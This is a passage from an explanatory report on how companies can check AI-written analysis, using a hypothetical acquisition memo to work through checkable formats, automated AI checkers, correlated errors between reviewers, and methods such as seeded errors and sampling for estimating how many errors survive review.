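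Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier studies to see whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. In 21, the combination did not do better. In three it did, but the AI's answer and confidence score were enough to produce the gain without an explanation. In the remaining five, the explanation clearly helped, and these were the only five in which it let people verify the answer. The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five successes, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public.

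For the sensor memo, a checkable explanation would quote the sentence that contains the growth rate, with its page number, and state the region and years the rate covers. The manager could then see within a minute that the 3 per cent is a worldwide figure. A reference to a 90-page market report alone would be accurate but nearly useless to her. Live formulas would similarly let her check the calculations.

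Nobody can verify an assumption about the next 20 years in this way, but the analysts can show how much the valuation depends on it. The next table gives the target's value in millions of euros, using the same formula and €8 million of cash flow.

| Discount rate | 2% growth | 3% growth | 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 114 | 133 | 160 |
| 10% | 100 | 114 | 133 |
| 11% | 89 | 100 | 114 |

Three of the nine values are below the asking price of €110 million. A change of one percentage point in either rate from the analysts' figures moves the value by €14 million to €19 million, whereas the missing warranty row moved it by about €7 million. The manager can tell from this that the two rates deserve most of her time, but not what those rates should be.

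To show what they left out, the analysts could also list the folders in the data room and mark the ones they opened. The manager would then see at a glance that nobody had read the customer contracts, which she could not have learned from the analysis itself, however well sourced it was.

Even a good format has limits. In the maze, a highlighted path that runs into a wall shows that the AI's path is wrong, but there may still be another way out. Likewise, if the quoted passage doesn't support 3 per cent, the manager knows the analysts' evidence is bad but not what the right rate is. Fok and Weld also cite experiments in which simply including an explanation increased people's trust in the AI, sometimes regardless of the explanation's quality. A page full of links could reassure a manager who opens none of them, so it is safer to put the supporting passage next to the claim, where she will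 read it anyway.

### Deciding before reading the answer

A company can also have the manager make her own estimates before she opens the memo. She could look at the target's accounts for 20 minutes and write down a range for the main assumptions. If she expected growth of 2 to 2.5 per cent and used a discount rate of 10 per cent, she would value the target at between €100 million and €107 million. The memo's €114 million would then stand out, and she would know that the difference came from the growth rate.

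Writing down an estimate before seeing the AI's analysis should reduce anchoring. Fok and Weld warn that explanations can anchor people who see them before forming their own opinion. But a first estimate doesn't fully protect against this. In the Nvidia experiment, managers who had already made a private forecast still raised it, on average, after consulting ChatGPT. A written estimate at least shows the manager how far she has moved, so she can ask what new fact justified the change.

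Her estimate could also make her stubborn, as people tend to defend a position once they have committed to it. She can reduce this risk by writing a range and keeping it to herself until she has read the memo. The asking price is also an anchor, and it is harder to deal with because she has probably known it for weeks.

Other procedures interrupt people just before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several of these "cognitive forcing functions", such as making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary of the results, people accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose a procedure based on its reviewers' preferences might choose a poor one.

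When errors are rare, rejecting more sound memos can cancel out the benefit of catching more flawed ones. For example, a forcing procedure might raise the share of flawed memos that a manager catches from 40 to 60 per cent, but also raise the share of sound memos that the manager rejects from 5 to 10 per cent (invented values).

| Per 1,000 memos | 10% flawed | 2% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra flawed memos caught | 20 | 4 |
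| Extra sound memos rejected | 45 | 49 |
| Wrong rejections per flaw caught | 2.3 | 12.3 |

If a wrong rejection costs €500 in delay and rework, the procedure saves money at the lower error rate only when a missed flaw would cost more than about €6,100. A bad acquisition would cost far more than that, but a bad monthly supplier comparison might not.

The procedures also take time that an overloaded manager lacks. Spending 20 minutes on an estimate for each of 18 memos would take six hours a week, or 15 per cent of her time, while doing it only for the two largest decisions would take 40 minutes. A forced wait also wastes her time unless she can do something useful in the meantime. Better formats save time, so it makes sense to introduce them first.

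### Where the next reviewers come from

All these methods assume that the company has someone who can judge the memo. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, models how AI could affect the supply of such people. Gan divides work into execution, which produces a first version, and evaluation, which judges whether that version is right. When AI makes execution cheaper, the share of output that anyone checks is

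φ = min{1, m + (1 − m) × V/(κG)}

Here m is the share of checking that machines can do at any volume, V is the time people have for checking, G is the number of drafts, and κ is the human time each draft needs. If machines do a fifth of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the number of drafts then doubles, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 0.4.

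Checkable formats help partly because they raise m. If m were 0.6, the checked share would start at 0.8 and fall only to 0.7 when the number of drafts doubled. Each draft would probably also need less human time, which would raise both figures. The formula doesn't measure how well the work is checked, so a share of 0.6 can still include careless checks.

V may shrink over time. Gan assumes that people learn to judge work by doing it, making mistakes and finding out what a correct result requires. An analyst who has built ten valuation models by hand knows where the totals go wrong. If AI builds the models, the company may save money on junior staff today but have fewer good reviewers later.

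The delay makes this easy to miss. In Gan's model, the number of senior evaluators next year is the number who stay plus the juniors who joined a fixed number of years ago and are now ready for promotion. Suppose a large company has 30 senior reviewers, loses one in 30 each year and promotes one junior a year after ten years' experience. If it halves its junior recruitment now, it will still have 30 reviewers ten years from now. The number will then start to fall towards 15, taking about two more decades to get halfway there, by which time the executive who cut recruitment will probably have retired.

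Cutting junior hiring for any reason would lead to fewer seniors. Gan's more distinctive prediction is that the remaining seniors will also be worse judges because they will have had less practice. No data exist yet to test this, because people who started work with generative AI have not reached senior posts.

Gan's empirical findings are less alarming. Gan scored 19,265 task descriptions from a US government database by how much execution the tasks involve. Employment in execution-heavy white-collar occupations has grown more slowly since 2012, with no detectable break after 2022, so AI can't have started the trend. Gan also found no fall in employment among young people in these occupations, but the data exclude those who were never hired.

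The evidence on AI's effect on hiring is mixed. Gan cites résumé data showing that junior employment fell by about 9 per cent, relative to other firms, at companies that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI. These companies hired fewer juniors and kept their senior staff. Another study Gan cites found that AI's apparent effect on hiring shrinks sharply, often until it is undetectable, after accounting for which jobs people can do from home.

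Gan's best evidence on checking comes from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The number of reviews grew about 16-fold between 2019 and 2026, from 4,764 to 75,859. Reviewing kept pace with submissions, at about four reviews per paper since 2021, partly because from 2025 ICLR required every submission to have an author who had registered to review. But the average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers reported slightly less confidence in their judgements than in 2019. Shorter reviews aren't necessarily worse, and the data can't show whether the growth in submissions caused either change.

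A company could copy the conference's rule by having each analyst who submits a memo check a colleague's. The capacity for checking would then grow with the number of memos, and the analysts would get practice at finding errors. They would not be ready to judge a discount rate on their own, so the manager would still have to review the assumptions and tell them what they had missed. Analysts get similar practice from verifying their own memos, which is another reason to require it.

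Experienced reviewers may need practice too. Bara expects senior staff to catch AI errors well at first, then gradually lose the ability, without anyone noticing, as they do less of the work themselves. Bara cites a guide for software teams that recommends "manual days", on which people work without AI. One manual day a month would take about 5 per cent of an analyst's working time. The company would pay for that time now, but the analyst might leave before she was ready to review acquisition memos.

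## Using AI systems to check AI-written analysis

New reviewers take years to train, so a company whose manager can't keep up with 18 memos a week will probably try to automate some of the checking first. The software company did this when it began using AI tools to review most of its code. Automated checkers range from simple programs that redo a sum to a second language model that reads the whole memo and criticises its reasoning.

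### What each kind of checker can settle

A mechanical test compares something in the memo with a fixed answer. A program can recalculate the valuation, check whether each cited report exists, and search a cited page for the number the analysts took from it. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the memo is. Checking whether the cited sources existed could have exposed the invented books in Deloitte's Australian report before the government received it.

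The sensor memo's growth rate would pass a simple text search because the figure appears in the cited report. A checker has to interpret the passage to notice that the figure is not the European rate, and that requires a language model. A language model can also raise points that no fixed test covers, but someone then has to decide whether the model is right.

| Flaw in the sensor memo | Automated check | What the check can settle |
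|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Program looks up the reference | Whether the source exists |
| Skipped warranty row | Program compares the sum with the rows above it | Whether the total includes every row |
| Worldwide growth rate used for Europe | Language model compares the claim with the passage | Usually, whether the passage supports the claim |
| Missing customer contract | Language model searches the data room for topics the memo omits | Whether the memo mentions the contract, but not how much it matters |
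| Doubtful discount rate, or the wrong question | Language model criticises the reasoning | Nothing, though it may raise a useful objection |

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested both kinds of checker on the accounts of 43 large US companies, changing one figure at a time. A program that checked 15 accounting relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity, raised no false alarms but caught only 52.8 per cent of the planted errors. It caught every mismatch between two financial statements, but only 14 per cent of the inconsistencies between years. The size of an error made almost no difference, because the program flagged any change, however small, that broke one of the 15 relationships, and nothing else. When Panda extended the list to 30 relationships, the program caught every error but also flagged every clean set of accounts, because some of the new relationships hold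 only if the accounts show every item.

A language model could in principle tell a real inconsistency from an item that the accounts leave out. Panda gave 14 models a checklist and 105 sets of accounts, 43 of them clean. Nine models flagged at least 95 per cent of the clean accounts, so their alarms were almost useless. The checklist may be part of the reason, since it contained simplified sums that real accounts don't always follow. One model raised no false alarms and caught 79 per cent of the errors when the planted figures were rounded like the rest. But with 43 clean sets, its actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 8 per cent.

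Language models are also better at finding figures than at calculating with them. In *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), their accuracy on financial spreadsheets was about 89 per cent for simple lookups but about 20 per cent for complex totals. These results support using a model to read the documents and an ordinary program to do the arithmetic.

AI models can judge a spreadsheet's structure well when they have a correct version to compare it with. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade financial models against a reference solution and a list of professional criteria. Its verdicts agreed with 92 per cent of 408 expert judgements. It flagged one formula that covered the wrong range of quarters, although the final answer happened to be right. But a company reviewing the memo on the sensor maker is unlikely to have a reference solution, since it would then have little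 need for the memo.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and people found errors planted in financial documents, most of them Chinese. Some errors required reasoning across the document, such as a claim of 10.9 per cent growth above a table that showed 5.7 per cent. GPT-4o found 57 per cent of these and people 44 per cent. But only 28 per cent of GPT-4o's objections were right, compared with 85 per cent of people's. A manager using it would have to dismiss about five false objections for every two correct ones.

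These tests date from May 2025, and current models would probably do better. GPT-4o may have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to write the errors. Long documents were particularly hard. The best model's combined score for finding errors and avoiding false objections was 60 out of 100 on short industry reports, but 29 on legal documents.

### When two checkers miss the same error

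Suppose an AI checker misses 20 per cent of errors and the manager misses 30 per cent. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. If the errors that escape one also tend to escape the other, the share is higher:

both miss = ab + ρ × √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

Here a and b are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is zero when they are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the calculation is

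0.06 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.183 ≈ 0.15

The AI checker misses 20 of every 100 errors. The manager would catch 14 of those 20 if her misses were independent of the checker's, but with a correlation of 0.5 she catches only about five, so about 15 per cent of all errors get past both.

The manager and the AI can miss the same errors because some errors are hard for anyone to find. The manager may also read less carefully once the AI has cleared a memo. Suppose the AI misses 20 per cent of errors, and this less careful reading raises the manager's miss rate on those errors from 30 to 75 per cent. Then 15 per cent of all errors escape both (0.2 × 0.75), even if the two have no blind spot in common.

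A second AI checker may add less than its accuracy suggests, because AI models can make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI models choose the better of two answers when the right choice was already known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. If two AI checkers each missed 20 per cent of errors and their misses had a correlation of 0.56, both would miss 13 per cent of errors, compared with 4 per cent if their misses were independent.

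Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For the three models, this is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. A majority vote among them was right 93.3 per cent of the time, little more than the single-model average of 92 per cent. On a second set of questions, about safety, the majority vote was right 68 per cent of the time, less than the single-model average of 71 per cent.

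Using a different company's model as the checker may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, but in newer tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, but the vote of all eleven was right less often than the vote of the three best.

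*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge, even at high effort. An analyst who drafts a memo with one chatbot and has another approve it therefore has less assurance than two independent opinions would give. None of these correlations is between an AI checker and a manager, so the 0.5 in her case is an assumption.

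### AI reviewers of scientific papers

AI and human reviewers seem to notice different things in scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from AI agents based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists assessed whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it was important and well supported.

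On average, 60 per cent of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards, compared with 48 per cent of those from each paper's best human reviewer. But between 82 and 86 per cent of the AI agents' criticisms were correct, compared with 92 per cent for the best human reviewers. The comparison may favour the agents because they could make at most five points per paper, while people could list any number of minor points.

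About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised, and 81.8 per cent of those were correct. This is good evidence that an AI reviewer can add to human review. Adding more AI reviewers is less promising, because they often repeat each other. When Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each from another, the two made the same point in 21 per cent of pairs from two AIs, 5 per cent of pairs from an AI and a person, and about 3 per cent of pairs from two people. Overlap is not always bad, since two good reviewers should both find a serious flaw. But a company that commissions two reviews of a memo would probably get a wider range of criticisms from one person and one AI than from two AIs.

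The scientists praised the agents for checking statistics and for opening the code submitted with a paper, which one scientist rarely did because it took too long. Their most common complaint was that the agents treated normal practice in a field as a fault. The agents also reported information as missing from papers that contained it. A similar agent reviewing the sensor memo might read every contract in the data room and then report that the analysts had left out a cost that appears on page 14 of the memo.

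AI reviews are practical in bulk. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes a system used at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, that reviewed all 22,977 papers in the main track's full review phase in less than a day, for under $1 each. The AI reviews included no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors and reviewers, who rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI's biggest advantage was in finding technical errors, but respondents also thought it more likely to dwell on minor issues. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 47 per cent agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49 per cent that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said it had changed their view of the paper. People chose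 whether to respond, so those with strong opinions may be over-represented.

Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in published papers. Their system, which looked for each kind of flaw in a separate stage, caught 64 per cent of them, compared with 43 per cent for a model that was only told to review the paper. The system caught 76 per cent of errors in technical correctness, but only 45 per cent of errors about the work's significance. The stage that checked significance had caught 53 per cent of the latter, so some of its findings were lost when the system wrote the final review. A manager who reads only an AI checker's summary could miss findings in the same way.

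### What to show the person who decides

People can also check an analysis themselves with help from AI, instead of receiving a finished review. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for a majority vote among people recruited online.

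The researchers then divided the sentences between the AI and people. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid answers that agreed as a measure of its confidence. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62 per cent. For the other 280 sentences, 15 per cent of the total, they used the majority verdict of several people. On those sentences, people were right 71 per cent of the time and the AI 60 per cent, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent. The gain might be smaller on new material, because the researchers chose a cut-off that worked well on these sentences.

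In further experiments, people judged the uncertain sentences with different kinds of help. Search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71 to 79 per cent when the AI's verdict was right, and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 per cent when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled out the benefit. When people saw only the search results and evidence, combining their majority verdicts with the AI's confident ones brought overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent.

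In a later round, after the pool of participants had gained practice, unaided individual accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75 to 83 per cent. Evidence no longer helped them significantly on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate than working unaided. An experienced manager may be more like these practised participants than the beginners. For the growth rate, it is safer to show her the passage from the trade report without a "verified" label. The company should also test whether the tool still helps after she has used it for some months.

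### Who checks the checker

Proponents of automated checking argue that only AI systems can keep up with the volume of AI-written analysis. A company that produces ten times as many memos can't hire ten times as many senior managers to review them, but it can run ten times as many automated checks. The AAAI-26 system supports the practical part of this argument, since it reviewed 22,977 papers in a day, which no group of people could have done.

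Critics reply that a person must still decide whether the AI checker is right, so the bottleneck shifts from reviewing the analysis to reviewing the checker. McKinsey's warning about running AI analysis through further AI models reflects a similar concern.

The first side is largely right about mechanical tests. Someone has to decide which relationships a program should check, but can do this once for thousands of spreadsheets, so nobody has to judge each result separately. This solution is narrow, however, since Panda's program caught only about half of the errors.

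The second side is right about objections that require judgement, but the manager may still be able to review more memos than before. Suppose an AI checker raises five objections per memo and she needs ten minutes to resolve each. If the checker replaces the 2.5 hours she spends on sources and calculations but not the 1.5 hours she spends on judgement, each memo takes her two hours and 20 minutes. She can then review 17 memos a week instead of ten, still one fewer than the 18 she receives. She could review more if the analysts resolved the simple objections before she saw the memo.

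She must also decide how far to trust the checker when it raises no objection. She can recheck a sample of the memos it has cleared, and the sample doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of memos. Sampling works for monthly supplier comparisons, which are numerous and alike, but much less well for acquisitions, because a company makes too few of them to learn how often the checker misses a bad strategic assumption.

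The evidence for using another AI to check the analysis is weaker than it first appears. Kim and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with a scientist on whether a criticism was correct 87.9 per cent of the time, while two scientists agreed with each other 85.8 per cent of the time. But most of the criticisms were correct, so a judge that approved every one would have scored almost as well. The correlated errors that Hossain and colleagues measured are another reason to expect less from each additional AI check.

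Even a perfect fact-checker would leave the committee to decide what it wants. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions of human preference. An AI tool can point out that the company could license sensor technology instead of buying a sensor maker, but the committee has to decide how much it values owning the technology.

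## Measuring the errors that survive review

A company can rarely tell from its existing records how many of its approved memos are wrong, even if it limits its memos, makes them easier to check and runs an AI checker over them.

A signature shows only that someone approved the work. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a court case in which a lawyer filed a document citing non-existent cases, and the trial court relied on them in an order that was later overturned. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) finds the same problem in New York's rules on AI-assisted court filings. A lawyer's signature certifies that she reviewed the filing, but whether her review worked depends on failure rates that nobody has measured. Guidance for the state's legal aid groups suggests tracking the share of AI outputs that reviewers accept the first time. Williams points out that a high share may mean a reliable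 tool or a lenient reviewer.

Complaints depend on how many errors people notice. If 5 per cent of approved supplier comparisons are wrong and buyers notice one error in ten, they will complain about 0.5 per cent of comparisons. They would complain just as often if only 0.5 per cent were wrong and they noticed every error.

Raees and Papangelis distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with an AI's advice. Measuring reviewers' trust doesn't show whether they accept right advice and reject wrong advice. To find that out, a company needs some outputs that it already knows to be right or wrong.

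Four methods give better evidence about work that a company produces in large quantities. The examples below use an invented company that produces 500 supplier comparisons a month.

### Planting known errors

A *seeded error* is a mistake that someone plants in work under review to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. An analyst verifies a comparison, introduces one error, records the change and sends the comparison to the reviewer with the others. After the reviewer decides, the analyst removes the error so that it can't reach a buyer.

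*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a careful version of this procedure to test AI reviewers of scientific papers. Each paper had one clean copy, to reveal false alarms, and three copies with planted errors. The errors were of four types and three levels of severity. Each altered copy contained only four, so that errors were about as sparse as in a real paper.

Suppose the company plants 40 errors over three months, each in a different comparison, and its reviewers catch 28. The catch rate, c, is 28 ÷ 40, or 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 55 to 82 per cent. In the same three months, the reviewers also catch 35 real errors among 1,500 ordinary comparisons. The number they missed is roughly

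escaped errors = real errors caught × (1 − c)/c

which gives 35 × 0.3/0.7, or 15. That is about 1 per cent of the 1,465 comparisons they approved. Using the ends of the interval for c, the number of escaped errors could be anywhere from about 8 to 29. The company must first confirm that the 35 objections were justified, because counting false alarms would inflate the estimate.

Airports have used this method for years. Their X-ray systems add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of 1 to 4 per cent of passengers' bags, then immediately show the screener whether the item was real. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who caught more projected items also caught more of the real items auditors tried to smuggle through, so the tests distinguish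 better screeners from worse ones.

A rough comparison of screeners required about 100 tests per screener. Reaching the reliability that experts recommend when a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, required an average of 214. A manager who reviews 18 memos a week, with errors planted in 3 per cent of them, would see about 25 planted errors a year and need four years to reach 100. Most companies would therefore have to combine results from several reviewers, and couldn't fairly use those results to discipline one person.

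The main weakness of planting errors is that they may be easier to catch than real ones. The screeners caught 79 per cent of the smuggled items, a lower share than they caught of the projected ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate 600 projected images, and 34 per cent looked artificial or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

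Tests of automated reviewers show a similar gap between planted errors and real ones. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), checks on AI-written database queries stopped 70 to 100 per cent of planted errors, depending on the type, but only 43.7 per cent of the AI's own wrong answers. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that AI reviewers of hardware designs missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones in the same designs. This may be because a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, while an AI-written bug sits in code that the AI generated to look right. A wrong growth rate in a fluent memo is more like the AI-written bug.

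If the company's reviewers caught 70 per cent of planted errors but only 44 per cent of real ones, the 35 real errors they caught would be out of a total of about 80. They would have missed about 45, three times the original estimate.

Planting mistakes that the company has found in its own past work should narrow the gap. Asking colleagues whether the planted errors look realistic is a weaker safeguard, because a plausible error can still be easier to find than a real one. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), people who didn't know which gaps in research plans were planted judged 91 per cent of the planted ones and 93 per cent of the real ones plausible, but those ratings don't show whether the two kinds were equally hard to find.

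Planted errors are more useful for comparisons. In *DataTrace* (2026), planted errors in data systems differed greatly from real ones, which were almost all silent logic errors, yet the AI models being tested ranked in the same order on both. A company can therefore use planted errors to see whether a new memo format helps, even if it can't trust the 70 per cent figure. It also needs to keep replacing the errors it plants. At the airport, catch rates rose over four years, perhaps partly because screeners had learned to recognise the images, and the number of tests needed for a rough comparison went from 93 to 189.

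Little is known about how well people catch errors in work that resembles a memo. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors.

### Redoing a random sample of approved work

*Re-performance* means independently redoing an analysis to see whether the result holds. The company picks approved comparisons at random, and someone competent redoes each one from the original sources without seeing the first answer. This method finds real errors, so it avoids the problem of artificial ones.

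If a share q of approved comparisons is flawed, the chance that n random ones are all sound is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still consistent with a clean sample, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of q that makes this chance 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 comparisons turn up no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1 per cent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 error-free comparisons. Ten error-free comparisons are consistent with an error rate as high as 26 per cent. The next table also gives the bound for samples that contain errors.

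| Errors found | 60 redone | 300 redone | 3,000 redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 2.6% | 0.26% |

Auditors reason in much the same way when they test a sample of a client's invoices to decide whether to rely on the rest. In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects part of a delivery and rejects all of it if too many items are defective. The company could redo 60 comparisons from each batch and release the batch only if all 60 were correct. A batch with a 5 per cent error rate would pass about one time in 20. But the company would also hold back 45 per cent of batches with an error rate of only 1 per cent.

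The method takes a lot of work. If redoing one comparison takes two hours, redoing 300 takes 600 hours and redoing 3,000 takes 6,000 hours, which is more than three years of one person's work. The people who redo the work also miss errors. If they notice only 80 per cent of flaws, the company should divide the bound by 0.8, which raises a bound of 1 per cent to about 1.25 per cent.

The formula also assumes that the sampled items are independent. In Lijo's experiment with company filings, an AI model wrote 140 briefs without an error, which gives a bound of 2.1 per cent. Lijo calls 140 a generous count because the briefs came from only 20 sets of filings. A company that checks nine figures in each of 100 memos hasn't checked 900 independent items, since one misread source can make several figures wrong.

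A company that uses its sample to choose which kinds of work no longer need review can overestimate the AI's accuracy on that work, as Lijo shows. Suppose an AI tool is right 80 per cent of the time on every kind of task, and the company tests ten drafts of each. By luck, about 38 per cent of the tasks will pass at least nine times, and their average score will be 93 per cent. The company should test a new sample from the tasks it has chosen before it stops reviewing them.

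### Comparing what two reviewers find

A company can estimate the number of errors in a batch of analyses the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many in a second catch are marked. Two reviewers check the same batch without talking to each other. Someone then removes the false alarms and matches the errors that both found.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15, which suggests that she catches two-thirds of errors. Her 20 would then be two-thirds of the total:

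estimated total = first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors ÷ shared errors = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different errors (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain. With numbers this small, anything from none to about 11 is plausible.

This method needs neither planted errors nor a full reworking of each comparison, but it gives the right total only if the two reviewers' misses are independent. Suppose a batch contains 20 obvious errors and 20 obscure ones, and each reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of finding each obvious error and a 10 per cent chance of finding each obscure one. Each reviewer finds about 20 errors, and about 16 of those are the same. Together they have found about 24 errors, and the formula gives a total of 25, so it suggests that one error remains when the true number is about 16.

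Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, shows which errors are likely to be hard for any reviewer to catch. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. Litvak knew about those seven because he had planted them, but if two reviewers both overlooked a missing customer contract, the overlap between their findings would not reveal it.

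The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on the spreadsheet and the other on the sources, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they have found nearly all of them. When both do the same job, their shared blind spots probably matter more, so the company should treat the estimate as a minimum.

### Assigning work at random

The company can learn what review adds, and whether AI has made the final work better or worse, by randomly assigning requests to three groups. In the first, AI drafts the comparison and a manager reviews it. In the second, AI drafts it and nobody reviews it. In the third, an analyst writes it without AI and a manager reviews it as usual. Auditors then check every finished comparison without knowing which group it came from. Buyers should not use the unreviewed comparisons until the auditors have cleared them.

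Here are invented results for 400 comparisons in each group:

| How the company produced the work | Flawed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft, reviewed | 16 | 4% |
| AI draft, not reviewed | 40 | 10% |
| Human draft, ordinary review | 20 | 5% |

Review lowers the error rate from 10 to 4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2.5 to 9.5. The reviewed AI work has slightly fewer errors than the human work, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The company would need about 6,700 comparisons in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of one percentage point.

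The group without AI matters because few companies know how often their old work was wrong. An executive who learns that 4 per cent of reviewed AI comparisons are flawed may want to stop using AI, even though the analysts' own comparisons were no better. If the analysts' error rate had been only 1 per cent, review would still have removed 60 per cent of the AI's errors, but the company would have four times as many errors as before it used AI.

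When AI saves time but lets more errors through, Lijo suggests calculating the cost per error at which the savings disappear:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

If AI saves 18 minutes per task but three more errors per hundred tasks survive review, it is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. For the trained consultants in BCG's clothing case, Lijo puts the break-even point at about 47 minutes per error, and he doubts that many clients would accept that.

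A short trial can give misleading results because reviewers change as they get used to a tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates the effect of first using an algorithm from the effect of growing used to it. If AI assistance first lowers a manager's error rate by 4 percentage points, but growing used to it raises the rate by 3 points over six months, the remaining benefit is 1 point. The paper also defines a *skilling effect*, the difference in performance between people who have lost the tool and people who never had it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials it reviewed dealt with repeated use.

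Randomly assigning individual comparisons makes this problem worse, because the same manager then works both with and without the tool and carries habits from one to the other. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning people to schedules instead. Some people always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. Even the simplest version of a six-month trial with monthly changes needs 12 reviewers, and with only one person on each schedule, the results would be very imprecise. Their method is for algorithms that make a single recommendation and don't change during the trial. They say the same ideas apply to generative AI, but their formulas don't cover it.

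### How much evidence is enough

A company can stop adding checks when

upper bound on the residual error rate × loss per error < cost of a further check

Suppose an error in a supplier comparison costs €4,000 and a further check costs €100. With 300 clean re-performances, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 per cent and the expected loss is at most about €40 per comparison, so another check isn't worth its cost. With only 60, the bound is 4.9 per cent and the expected loss could be as high as €195. The true error rate may be just as low, but the company doesn't yet have the evidence to rely on that. The rule is cautious because it treats the further check as certain to catch every remaining error.

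The number of clean re-performances needed is about three times the loss from an error divided by the cost of the check. That is 120 for this comparison, or about 2,160 if the contract runs for three years and an error costs €72,000. For an acquisition memo with €10 million at stake and a four-hour check costing €400, the number is 75,000, which is more than any company could collect.

The same reasoning can justify dropping a review altogether. In Lijo's experiment, checking every line of a brief took 27 minutes and an escaped error wasted 600 minutes, so checking was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 per cent of briefs were wrong. About 67 briefs without an error are enough to show that the rate is lower, and the AI had written 140. At those stakes the company could have skipped the review, but only after someone had counted the errors in enough briefs to show that the rate was below 4.5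 per cent.

### When old measurements stop applying

A residual error rate applies only to the model, task and workload for which it was measured. Williams notes that AI models change continuously, sometimes without a change of name, so users have to collect the evidence again. A tool that summarises short documents well may fail when it drafts arguments from long ones, although both jobs look like ordinary drafting. A heavier workload matters even if the tool stays the same, because a catch rate measured when managers had four hours for each memo is weak evidence of how many errors they would catch in two.

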